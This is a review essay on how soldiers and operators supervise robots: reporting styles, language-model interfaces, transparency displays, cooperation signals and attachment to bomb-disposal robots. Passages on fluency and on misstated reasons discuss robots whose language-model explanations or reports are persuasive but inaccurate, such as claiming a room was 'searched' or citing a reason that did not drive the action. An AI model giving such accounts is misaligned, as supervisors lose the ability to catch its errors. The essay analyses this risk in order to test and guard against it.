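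The style made no difference to how accurately people answered the robot, but it did seem to affect how well they watched the road. In heavy traffic, the non-directive group took 6.0 seconds on average to identify an armed person, and the directive group took 4.0. In light traffic, the two groups were about equally fast. Over both sessions, the non-directive group identified 59% of people correctly and the directive group 73%, though the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The report also gives two different figures for the non-directive group's accuracy in heavy traffic, 49.4% and 60.0%, without explaining why they differ.

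For the road watch, the researchers relied on effect sizes instead of significance tests because they had few participants, and they considered any difference above 0.5 worth reporting. In groups this small, about one comparison in six would exceed 0.5 by chance if style had no effect, and the researchers made dozens. The two-second delay is the most convincing result because it was statistically significant and appeared where they had expected the extra message to matter.

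### When people do not feel the extra work

The two groups gave almost the same overall workload ratings on the NASA-TLX, 51.6 for non-directive and 53.0 for directive, and the directive group reported more physical demand. But eye tracking showed that the non-directive group's blinks lasted longer, by nearly a full standard deviation, and that their eyes stopped on more points in heavy traffic. Wright and colleagues interpreted both as signs of greater mental load.

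They think feedback explains the difference between the groups. The non-directive group heard after every answer whether the robot agreed, which may have made them feel competent and so made the work feel lighter, while the directive group never learned how they were doing. In the journal version of the study, Wright, Lakhmani and Chen also suggest feedback as the likely reason, but nobody tested its effect separately.

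There are more ordinary explanations. The non-directive group had an extra message to read, so their eyes would have stopped on more points even if reading it took no effort. Long blinks can also be a sign of tiredness. The researchers report that heavier traffic affected pupil size and the number of points people looked at, but not blinking, which is odd if blinking measures workload. The questionnaire has a similar problem. Doubling the traffic did not raise overall workload scores in either group, although both groups identified fewer armed people.

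The slower responses in heavy traffic suggest that the extra message did take up some of the supervisor's attention, whatever the blinks meant. If so, a supervisor close to her limit may not know it. If her platoon leader asks whether she can take on another robot, she might sincerely say yes even though she already needs two more seconds to notice a man with a gun.

### When robots should report, and how

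*Soldier–Robot Team Communication* (Barber, Abich and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2016 experiment at Fort Benning that placed soldiers in a simulated Middle Eastern town. Their main task was to spot threats among the soldiers and civilians they passed, who appeared at a rate of 15, 30 or 60 a minute. Meanwhile, a robot took its own route through the town, and participants could press one button for a text report or another for an image report.

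Soldiers wanted reports more or less often depending on the difficulty of the main task. About 75% of them quickly settled on one format. According to a summary in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Soldier-Robot Team Communication*, they preferred condensed text but liked having more than one format available. Their preference for text is understandable, because when 60 people appear each minute, a soldier who spends four seconds on a report may miss four of them.

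But the format soldiers prefer may not be the best one for supervision. In the experiment, a text report gave the number of threats near the robot, while an image showed them marked with boxes. A soldier who reads "4 threats" cannot tell that one is a farmer with a shovel, or that the robot has missed a fifth, but she might notice either mistake in the image. Sending short text by default and an image on request seems a reasonable compromise, provided that soldiers do sometimes request the image.

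In the experiment, the robot also asked soldiers for help choosing a route or identifying a building. The longer soldiers took to respond, the higher they rated their workload and the less they liked the display. The correlation does not establish the cause. A confusing display could have slowed soldiers down and tired them, or soldiers who were already overloaded could have been slow to answer.

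Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, summarise a simulation in which people supervised a convoy while software suggested route changes. Short text explanations reduced people's misuse of the software, but superfluous information made their performance worse. Together with the delay in Wright's experiment, this suggests that designers should check that each extra message is useful, including polite ones that only acknowledge an answer.

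Mobility Engineering Technology also describes a recommendation that robots adjust how often they report to the difficulty of the soldier's main task. The robot would need some way to judge that difficulty and to tell urgent reports from routine ones. During a firefight, for example, it should report immediately that it has lost sight of the back door, but wait until the shooting stops to report that its battery is at 60%.

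### Language models as interpreters

JUDI and the software in the fourth experiment worked from examples of how people speak to robots. A large language model, trained on vast amounts of text, can handle phrasings that nobody collected beforehand, and can write a plan or a computer program to carry out the order. This makes speaking freely to a robot much more practical than in 2020. It is harder to tell whether speech works better than the maps and menus that soldiers already use.

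Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, measured success, time and workload with ten drone operators. In a simulated disaster area, one drone mapped obstacles, another searched for survivors by their heat and a third relayed radio signals. A collision, a lost link or flying into a dangerous wind zone ended the mission. In the full system, the operator spoke or drew on an image, and the model produced a plan with a short summary, its reasoning and the program code. Nothing flew until the operator approved. Each method had 100 trials:

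| Who makes the plan | Missions completed | Average time | Workload, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code | 87% | 1,295 s | 71.2 |
| Basic language model | 11% | 393 s | 68.5 |
| Model with drone knowledge and worked examples | 62% | 387 s | 42.8 |
| The same model, with the operator reviewing plans | 94% | 463 s | 28.3 |

The time saving is large, but it is measured against writing and debugging Python code, which squad leaders do not do in combat. The improvement in completed missions over hand-written code, from 87% to 94%, is small enough that it could be due to chance. Ji and colleagues describe the drop in workload from 71.2 to 28.3 as 42.9%, but it is a drop of 42.9 points, or 60%. They also write that reviewing plans raised workload from 28.3 to 42.8, but their table shows the reverse. If the table is right, people found it less tiring to check plans than to watch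 unchecked ones fail, which is possible but surprising.

Operator review raised the success rate from 62% to 94% and added 76 seconds per mission. This does not show that operators were good at spotting flawed plans, because half of the failures without review came from wind zones that appeared only after the mission had started. In the paper's example of a correction, the operator receives a weather alert and tells the drones to avoid the north-west. She gives the model information it did not have, which is valuable but much easier than finding a mistake in a plausible plan. The researchers did not plant such mistakes, so it is unknown how many the operators would have approved.

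Civilian studies compare conversational interfaces with graphical displays more directly, and their results are less favorable to conversation. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), people solved industrial problems with either a language-model chatbot or a dashboard. They found the chatbot less demanding, but it did not make them more accurate overall. It was faster for the easy task, but that advantage disappeared as tasks grew more complex. In a smaller exploratory study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), neither interface was clearly better as demands rose, and participants tended to want different kinds of support at different stages.

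Practice may further favor graphical interfaces over speech. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) cites earlier research in which natural language became less appealing as people mastered a graphical interface. Much of that research predates today's language models, but soldiers train on their equipment for months, so tests on beginners probably overstate how useful speech would be to trained soldiers.

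Natural speech may also be less accurate than careful speech. *IntenBot* (2026) tested a system that combines voice with other signals so that people can leave out details when they speak. Commands that stated every detail aloud were the most accurate, while looser forms gave people more freedom but sometimes led to mistakes. This is a good reason to keep the fixed phrases that soldiers already use on the radio, even when the software no longer needs them.

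The evidence on drones is mostly about preferences and completed missions. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with professional experience of drones or robots watched clips of different control systems and generally preferred the language-model version. Delays weakened that preference on long, complex tasks, and watching a clip is very different from controlling a drone. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), one plain-language instruction started a reconnaissance mission by several drones, which found the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions. Armies most need a comparison of such instructions with manual route planning on time, workload and error detection, which the system's developers plan to carry out.

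Procurement is moving faster than this research. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports on the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a programme to let one person task many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. An official involved promises that it will "cut operator workload". Lower workload would not show that the operator catches more errors, whether she speaks, types or draws on a map. For now, the best guess is that she should say what she wants done and use a map to show where. Touching a doorway on a floor plan avoids having to work out with the robot which doorway is on its left.

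### Fluency and overestimating the robot

A robot that talks well may seem to understand more than it does. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) warns that language models can give robots explanations that are convincing and wrong. This warning does not come from an experiment, but some evidence suggests that a robot's words alone can raise trust. Wright and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people rated a robot as more trustworthy when it described its uncertainty and expected results, even though its reliability had not changed.

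*Trust Through Transparency* (2025) used a model that handles both images and text to explain a mobile robot's movements to 30 students and staff. Self-reported trust rose by 16.7% and understanding by 23.3%. These ratings do not show whether the extra trust matched the robot's reliability or whether participants would have noticed a false explanation.

Other findings suggest that people are not so easily impressed. The commanders who spoke to the Army's software used fewer than half as many different words as those who spoke to a hidden person, apparently a sensible adjustment to software that understood speech poorly. In Wright's experiment, people did not trust a robot more, or rate it as more intelligent, when it commented on every answer and sometimes disagreed than when it stayed quiet. In a 2009 study that Wright and colleagues describe, Chinese participants trusted a robot more when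 it made suggestions indirectly, while German participants rated the indirect robot much lower and were less likely to follow it.

This second group of findings is less reassuring than it looks, because the Army's software failed in obvious ways, by asking again or giving an answer that made no sense, and people seem to have adapted. A language model can turn the same misunderstanding into a smooth, sensible sentence. Suppose the robot that missed the man under the blankets reports, "I searched the back room and found nobody." It looked in from the doorway, so "searched" is misleading, but the squad leader can't tell that from the sentence. The squad leader would know what to check from a clumsier report, such as "Back room: viewed from door, no person detected."

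Soldiers probably do risk overestimating robots that speak using language models, but the size of that risk is unknown. Researchers could measure it by having two groups of soldiers work with the same robot and the same planted errors, giving the robot a fluent voice for one group and a terse voice for the other, then counting how many errors each group caught. Meanwhile, designers can require the robot to report where it looked from and show the picture it took there whenever it says "clear".

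## Showing the supervisor what a robot intends and why

A supervisor needs to know what a robot is about to do, and why, to stop a mistake before it happens. Transparency is the extent to which a robot shows its plans, reasons, expected results and uncertainty. In experiments, more transparency has usually helped people accept good advice from a machine, but the evidence that it helps them catch bad advice is much weaker.

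### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the best-known guide to designing such displays, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. The model sets out what a machine must show to support each of Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. Level 1 is the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasons, including the limits it had to work within. Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are.

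Suppose a robot carrying water and ammunition is driving along a road to a rally point, and it turns off onto a farm track. The squad leader's display could show this:

| Level | On the display | A mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new line on the map, along the track to the same rally point | The track crosses another squad's line of fire |
| 2 | "Road bridge blocked. Source: drone image, 06:10" | Engineers cleared the bridge at 07:00 |
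| 3 | "Arrival 08:20, 15 minutes late, battery 20%. Track may be soft" | She needs 35% of the battery to bring back a wounded soldier |

With only level 1, the detour looks sensible and she can't tell that the robot is relying on an old picture. Supervisors often know things that the software doesn't. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) argue in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* that reasons are most useful in these cases, because a person who sees that a plan depends on an outdated constraint can tell the software to ignore it.

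In Endsley's account, each level of situation awareness builds on the one before, but a display can skip a level. Chen, Procci and colleagues suggest that a supervisor in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. In the example, showing only those would hide the mistake about the bridge. Leaving out the reasons is safe only if the likely mistakes would show up elsewhere, which a designer can't always know in advance.

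A display can show much of this information graphically. One prototype drew a proposed route as a dashed line that became solid when the supervisor approved it. Another proposal made a vehicle's icon larger the sooner the vehicle could arrive, and used the icon's opacity to show how well the vehicle suited the task. The supervisor could then see why the software had passed over the nearest vehicle. If the radio link fails, the map can mark where contact ended and the route the vehicle was programmed to follow afterwards.

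Uncertainty is harder to show. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks slight, although it cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 1%. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges or pictures instead of single numbers. They also recommend describing military outcomes in terms of success, because people take bigger risks when a choice is framed as a loss. Describing outcomes this way may suit a commander choosing a plan better than a supervisor looking for errors, since "95% safe" gives the supervisor little reason to check.

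They did not expect transparency to raise trust in general, because showing more about an unreliable robot should make people trust it less.

### Choosing plans in the IMPACT experiments

IMPACT was a US Defense Department project to let one person manage several kinds of uncrewed vehicle in tasks such as defending a base. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the idea in a simulation with college students. For each mission, the software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Plan A was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence message.

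Each student did eight missions with each of three displays. The basic display showed only the plan. The next added reasons, using text and a wheel whose wedges showed how factors such as speed and sensor coverage had counted. The fullest display also showed uncertainty, for example a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, gives the rates from which this table is calculated:

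| Display | Plan A accepted when right | Plan A rejected when wrong | Good choices in 8 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

Students with the basic display made only slightly more good choices than the five they would have made by always accepting Plan A. Showing reasons helped them both accept good plans and reject bad ones. Showing uncertainty helped them reject bad plans but hardly changed how often they accepted good ones.

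These gains came without slower responses or a higher workload. Students also trusted the software's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, but their trust in its analysis of information did not change.

This is some of the best evidence for transparency, because the researchers planted errors and counted how many of them people caught. But the conditions were favourable. The software was wrong three times in eight, which gave people good reason to check it, and the information on the display was always accurate. Showing the software's reasons was also a good way to expose these errors, because a student who had just read a relevant intelligence message could notice that the reasons left it out.

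Kimberly Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a redesigned screen, and separated expected results from uncertainty. Even their least informative display included reasons. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, students again performed best when they saw all the information, and their workload did not rise, but they took longer to decide. Bhaskara adds that the students rated the display with uncertainty as the least usable, and that the first account of the experiment gave too few statistics to show which differences were significant.

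### Understanding the Autonomous Squad Member

The Autonomous Squad Member was a simulated robot that carried supplies for soldiers on foot. It chose for itself when to move forward, go around an obstacle or seek cover. In one experiment, participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while keeping track of the robot through small icons. Each participant used four displays, which added the robot's reasons, predictions and uncertainty one at a time. The experimenters measured how well participants understood the robot using Endsley's pause-and-question test.

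Participants predicted the robot's future state better when the display included the robot's own predictions. They also trusted the robot most with that display. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload was the same with every display. The differences were modest. The choice of display accounted for about 6% of the variation in how well people understood the robot's reasons and about 10% of the variation in trust.

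People understood the robot's reasons better when they saw reasons and predictions than when they saw reasons alone. Bhaskara reports no other significant difference in understanding, so no display with reasons was clearly better than the one that left them out. Perhaps a single icon conveyed too little, or people could already guess the reasons from what the robot did.

The project's last study looked at what happens when the robot makes mistakes. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes participants watching soldiers and the robot cross a simulated training course. The robot sometimes misunderstood events, while the soldiers always reacted to them correctly. The robot always gave a reason for its action and an expected outcome, and in some trials it also showed the underlying logic.

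After seeing one error, participants rated the robot as less reliable and trusted it less, even when it showed its logic. Its reliability ratings slowly recovered if it made no more mistakes. But until the end, participants stayed less confident in their own judgement of its reliability than people who had never seen an error. Showing the logic raised trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information.

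Participants had learned that the robot could misread a situation, so their fall in trust is not a failure of transparency. The lasting loss of confidence is more worrying, because it suggests that participants did not learn from the extra logic which situations to doubt. Since every robot gave some explanation, the study can't show whether explaining is better than giving no explanation. Nor can it show whether participants who had seen an error would have caught the next one sooner, because they only watched and gave ratings.

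### Why the findings disagree

Bhaskara reviewed five studies in 2017 and found no clear pattern in how much information people should get. Giving people the machine's reasons tended to improve their performance, but adding further information sometimes made it worse. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a larger review of 17 experiments, about half of them military, was more favourable. It found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people supervised machines or responded to their proposals, though results varied with the task and the display.

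In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) summarise a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency brought a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. It also made people depend more on the machine. Better performance and greater dependence can easily go together when the machine is usually right.

An Australian experiment shows how this can happen. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had up to 25 seconds to weigh travel time, fuel and the risk of detection. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions it also showed how it had calculated each score:

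| | Less explanation | More explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, 1–10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, 1–5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

With this display, speed, workload and trust all improved, and students made about four more good choices in every 100 missions. But they caught almost no more of the software's errors. An army that did not test error detection would think the display was a clear success.

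Signal detection theory helps explain the result by separating sensitivity from bias. Sensitivity (d′) is how well people tell right advice from wrong. Bias (c) is how ready they are to agree regardless of the advice, and a more negative value means they are readier. More explanation raised d′ from 1.81 to 2.15, so students became better judges. With an unchanged bias, this should have raised their rejection of wrong advice by about five percentage points. But c moved from −0.25 to −0.39, and the greater readiness to agree cancelled out the gain. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment in which more explanation made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

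The kind of error probably explains part of the difference from IMPACT. In IMPACT, the software's reasons left out something the student had just read. In the Australian task, the software missed or miscalculated the effect of something like rain. Students had the information to check for this, but it took work to find a missing symbol or a wrong number in a graph.

Tatasciore and colleagues summarise an experiment from *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* in which participants were told beforehand how reliable the software would be. More explanation helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high, possibly because they did not look closely at the explanations of software they expected to be right. This is a problem for armies, which will mostly want to field robots that are usually right.

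There is some contrary evidence. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* cites a study with a simulated drone swarm. In that study, trust based on reliability made people rely on the swarm more, while trust based on transparency led them to reject more of its wrong advice.

#### Display design and time pressure

More information does not always increase workload. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students a similar task with three amounts of information. Students with no extra information were fastest, taking 14.2 seconds over a correct decision. Those who saw only the software's final score for each factor took 19.9 seconds and rated their workload at 59 out of 100. Those who also saw how the software had reached the scores took 15.7 seconds and rated their workload at 53. The researchers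 attribute this improvement to simple symbols that people could read quickly.

Gegoff and colleagues also tested the extra information without a recommendation. It improved people's choices only when a recommendation came with it, although the difference between the two situations was not statistically significant.

Even a few extra words can do harm if their meaning is unclear. In the convoy simulation from the previous section, short explanations such as "Dense fog ahead" helped people judge suggested route changes and reduced misuse of the software. When the explanation also included the age of the report, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour", people had to guess whether the fog was still there, and they accepted bad suggestions about as often as people who got no reasons. The group that supervised best, which got reasons without times, also reported the lowest trust. In a second experiment,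 where participants had information about both routes from the start, reasons brought little benefit and seemed to make people prone to complacency perform worse.

The age of a report can still be vital, as with the blocked bridge. A display could show what that age implies, for example "image is two hours old; bridge may have reopened".

Time pressure is the least tested of these explanations. In 2017, Bhaskara noted that nobody had checked whether it would weaken the benefits of transparency. The later experiments had time limits, but students who need more than ten seconds to compare two vehicles at a desk would probably need longer in a firefight or skip the explanation.

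Explaining the software before the mission takes up none of a supervisor's attention in combat. In a ship-steering simulation, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students in advance which factors a collision-avoidance aid considered. The students followed its advice more, and steered more safely, than people in an earlier experiment. However, the researchers had also changed the aid to account for the rules for passing other ships, so the students may simply have preferred its new advice. Armies have far more time for such instruction than laboratories do.

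Most of these participants were students. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, however, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested 34 ship navigators with a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The related dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload. This suggests the effects are not limited to beginners, although navigators work in much calmer conditions than soldiers in a firefight.

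### Explanations that misstate the reasons

In the Australian experiments, the display showed the calculation that produced the recommendation. If the software overlooked the rain, the rain was missing from the graph. Because the explanation matched the calculation even when the advice was wrong, the supervisor could find the error.

Many current AI systems do not work this way. A neural network that recognises objects has no list of reasons to display, so designers add software that estimates which parts of the image influenced the result. A large language model can write a reason in fluent English, but the way it produces text does not guarantee that this reason determined the action. In the search-and-rescue system that Ji and colleagues tested, the drones followed code that the model generated, so an operator who read only the summary of a plan before approving it would be trusting that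 the summary matched the code.

Suppose the supply robot left the road because its software wrongly scores gravel as easier to drive on than tarmac, but the display gives the blocked bridge as the reason. The squad leader knows that the bridge was blocked at dawn, so she accepts the detour. If the robot had given no reason, she might have asked for one. The false reason also leads her to expect detours near damaged bridges, so she will be unprepared when the robot turns onto gravel somewhere else. If she tells the robot that the bridge is open, it will still take the gravel track.

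The experiments on transparency did not test persuasive but false explanations, so how much these would harm supervision is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from Tatasciore and colleagues, who had the software label each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident for some students. The labels were accurate on average, since highly confident advice was right 90% of the time and somewhat confident advice 60%. But students rejected only 64% of the wrong recommendations labelled highly confident, compared with 74% of the other wrong recommendations. If accurate labels can make errors harder to catch, a persuasive false explanation could well do more harm.

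People can catch false information when they can check it. After each choice, Gegoff and colleagues asked students whether the software's calculations had been accurate. The students answered correctly 93% of the time with a recommendation and 94% without one. The calculations contained errors in roughly a third of the missions, so somebody who always answered "accurate" would have been right only about two thirds of the time. But unlike a squad leader reading about a bridge she cannot see, these students had the original data on the same screen, had to answer the question every time, and learned at once whether they were right.

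If the drone image appeared next to the stated reason, the supervisor could check whether the bridge was blocked, but not whether the blockage caused the detour. Engineers can test that by rerunning the decision in a simulator with the bridge marked open. If the robot still turns onto the track, the explanation was false, and they should fix or remove it before a supervisor relies on it.

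## Cooperative behaviour and human-like robots

People use "cooperation" to describe at least three different things about a robot. The first is coordinating its work with the team's, for example by reporting that the stairs are blocked before the squad leader sends anyone up them. The second is giving social signals, such as a smile or a look of regret. The third is looking like a person or an animal. A metal box on tracks can coordinate well, and a friendly face does not ensure that a robot will report blocked stairs.

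Team members who share a goal can still fail to coordinate. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, a survey of human-shaped robots, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) use "cooperation" to mean pursuing a shared goal and "coordination" to mean keeping everyone's actions compatible. Two robots searching the same building share a goal, but they can block each other in a doorway.

### A software pilot in a drone crew

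In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) tested coordination in crews of three flying a simulated reconnaissance drone. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled speed and height, and a photographer set the camera and took pictures of targets. They communicated only by typed messages. A good picture depended on a fixed sequence: the navigator told the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agreed on a height and speed, and the photographer told the others whether the picture was good.

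The researchers compared three types of crew, with ten crews of each type. In the first, the pilot was software that the Air Force Research Laboratory had built from about 2,400 rules modelled on human thinking. It predates today's language models, and its two human partners had to follow a template when they wrote to it. In the second, the pilot was a novice, like the other two crew members. In the third, the pilot was an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

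| Average | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates crew members volunteered | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests for the same thing | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with the software pilot did about as well overall as crews of novices, since the 44-point difference could be due to chance. But they were less efficient at each target, and the software had the worst score of the three pilots. The software flew well when simple programs filled the other two seats, averaging 889 over 120 test runs, which is better than the novices managed. It did worse with human partners, probably in part because it malfunctioned. In four missions it did not respond to the crew at all, and the researchers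 had to estimate the missing scores.

Cooke and colleagues think the expert's crews did best because information reached people before they asked for it. This could matter because typed messages are not read immediately. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a message. A photographer who has to ask for the drone's height therefore waits about 21 seconds for the request and the reply to be opened, plus typing time, while the drone keeps moving towards the target. If the pilot sends the height unprompted, only one message is delayed, and the photographer may read it before needing the number. People also ask only for information they know they lack, so the photographer has no reason to ask if the pilot changes height without saying so.

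The data support this explanation only in part. Cooke and colleagues describe the software's crews as requesting information more than volunteering it. Those crews did volunteer the fewest updates and repeat the most requests, but they also asked the fewest questions about each other's status. They asked about six per mission throughout, while the number from novice crews fell from 14 in the first mission to 7 in the last. The software's crews may have communicated less overall, perhaps because writing to a template was tedious. The expert was also better at flying, so nobody can tell how much of the advantage of the expert's crews came from well-timed messages.

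Even so, a robot that volunteers the right information would help a supervisor who is too busy to ask. But the dialogue experiments by Wright and colleagues suggested that unneeded messages take up a supervisor's attention. A useful rule is for the robot to send an update early if it could change her next decision. A robot following this rule would report blocked stairs while her soldiers are still on the ground floor, but it usually wouldn't report that it is moving.

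Software has since done better in some team tasks. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* found that mixed teams of people and AI outperformed all-human teams in a simulated emergency exercise. How strongly people felt that their team thought alike did not predict how well it performed, so asking soldiers whether a robot feels like part of the team is a poor way to measure coordination.

### When a smile helps and when it hurts

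The work on social signals comes mainly from Celso de Melo of the Army Research Laboratory and Kazunori Terada of Gifu University in Japan. They used a game called the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. These are the points in de Melo and Terada (2020), *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
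|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 5 each | 2 for you, 7 for partner |
| You defect | 7 for you, 2 for partner | 3 each |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 7 points instead of 5 if the partner cooperates and 3 instead of 2 if the partner defects. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 3 when they could have had 5 by cooperating. Participants played 20 rounds, and their points became tickets in a $30 lottery.

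*Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) reports an earlier experiment in which 945 people in the United States and Japan played 20 rounds with a partner shown as a face on the screen. Participants were told that the partner was either a person or a machine, but it was always a computer script that defected first and then copied the participant's previous move. The "cooperative" face showed joy when both players had cooperated and regret when it had exploited the participant. The "competitive" face showed regret when both had cooperated, because it had missed a chance to exploit the participant, and joy when it had taken that chance.

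People cooperated in about 45% of rounds with the cooperative face, which smiled after a shared success, and 29% with the competitive face, which gave the same smile after a betrayal. With a face that never changed, they cooperated in 37% to 39% of rounds, but the differences from the other two faces were too small to rule out chance. Expressions also affected how people treated machines. When the partner's face looked as if it came from the other country, people cooperated in 41% of rounds with a supposed human and 34% with a supposed machine, but this gap was not significant when the face was cooperative.

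The 2020 experiment varied the partner's strategy. A generous partner always cooperated after the participant had cooperated, and sometimes forgave a defection. An extortionate partner defected first and often kept defecting, but cooperated just enough that the participant earned the most by cooperating. Among the 321 participants, the partner's strategy changed the cooperation rate by about 31 percentage points, and its expressions changed it by about 10. Expressions clearly affected cooperation with the generous partner but had no significant effect with the extortionate one, whose friendly faces people found less genuine.

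De Melo and Terada conclude that an extortionist gains nothing by smiling. This is plausible, but the standard test of whether expressions mattered more with one partner than the other was not significant (p = 0.068). They also report a much stronger result from a test of whether cooperation was highest with the generous partner who showed cooperative emotions, but the large effect of generosity alone could produce most of that result.

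De Melo told Army Times that this research was at a very early stage. Its relevance to supervision is limited, because the game is about whether to risk being cheated, and a squad leader doesn't suspect her robot of cheating her. She needs to know whether the room is empty, and a robot that smiles every time it reports "clear" doesn't help her judge that. An expression could help if it changed with the quality of the evidence, for instance if the robot looked doubtful when its camera had a poor view. An amber light might signal that uncertainty just as well.

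Recent studies make it harder to generalise about how people treat machines. De Melo and Terada found no difference between American and Japanese participants, but *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) did. In a single-round game, 36% of Americans cooperated with an AI and 49% with a human, compared with 41% and 42% of Japanese participants. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) had 1,152 people play games in which they could first talk with language models. Models with a selfish or a wholly cooperative persona got less cooperation than human partners did. Only those with a "fair" persona matched humans, even though they sometimes broke their promises. Soldiers need robots that keep their promises, so the behaviour that wins cooperation in these games is a poor model for a military robot.

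### Attachment to bomb-disposal robots

Stories about soldiers who love their robots are common. An account from Utrecht University repeats press reports of "battlefield promotions" and a robot's funeral with a 21-gun salute. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) attributes the story of the salute to a Reddit user. Such stories may be true, but they cannot show how common attachment is or whether it changes what soldiers do.

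Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel for *The Quiet Professional*. All of them defined a robot as a tool or a machine, but many had named their robots and some spoke of them with affection. One soldier used to coax a robot called Elly with "C'mon honey". Another crew, who often slept in their truck, named their robot Danielle so that the youngest member would have "a woman to cuddle with at night". The robot was later blown up. A Navy team leader described being angry at losing a robot, then a little sad, then glad that the bomb had hit only a machine, and ended by calling the robot a "poor little fella".

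One soldier said that if his team felt anything towards a robot, it was usually anger and frustration, because the machines lost contact or spun in circles for no obvious reason. Some operators saw the robot as an extension of their own hands, and some said they could tell who was driving it by how it moved.

The interviewees reported that danger to the robot did not affect their decisions, though Elly's operator answered "yes and no". He would always send the robot before a person, but after four months he knew how its controls behaved, and if it blew up he would have to learn those of a new robot. This practical reason for protecting a machine would apply equally to a favourite rifle.

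Carpenter is less sure that attachment is harmless. In Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, a University of Washington article, she worries that a soldier who is attached to a robot might hesitate to use it. Her interviews cannot settle whether this happens, because people trained to put human life first are unlikely to tell a researcher that they risked a colleague for a machine, and may not know whether they ever hesitated too long.

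A University of South Australia experiment (UniSA, 2019) measured behaviour in a simulation, giving some teams a personified robot and others a plain one. Teams with the personified robot were 12% less likely to put it in danger of destruction, according to Defence Connect. If that figure is relative, a team that would risk a plain robot 50 times would risk a personified one 44 times. Participants spared the robot by working harder and accepting more danger to themselves. Teams that held their robots back achieved about as much overall as teams that used them, so a commander who looked only at results would not have noticed the difference in how teams used their robots.

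This experiment is better evidence than a funeral, but accepting "personal risk" in a simulation puts nobody in danger. A soldier walking towards a real bomb has a strong reason to remember that the robot is replaceable. The experiment shows that personifying a robot can change people's choices when the stakes are low, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in combat.

Soldiers take risks for robots, often without any attachment. One of Carpenter's interviewees said he sometimes had to walk out and retrieve a robot that had lost its connection or become tangled in the cord of an explosive charge. In October 2026 a Ukrainian civilian stepped into danger to move an obstacle out of a ground robot's way, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone* (2026). The simplest explanation is that the person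 wanted the mission to succeed. To detect attachment, a researcher would have to test whether people take more risks for a robot with a name than for an unnamed one that is equally useful and equally hard to replace.

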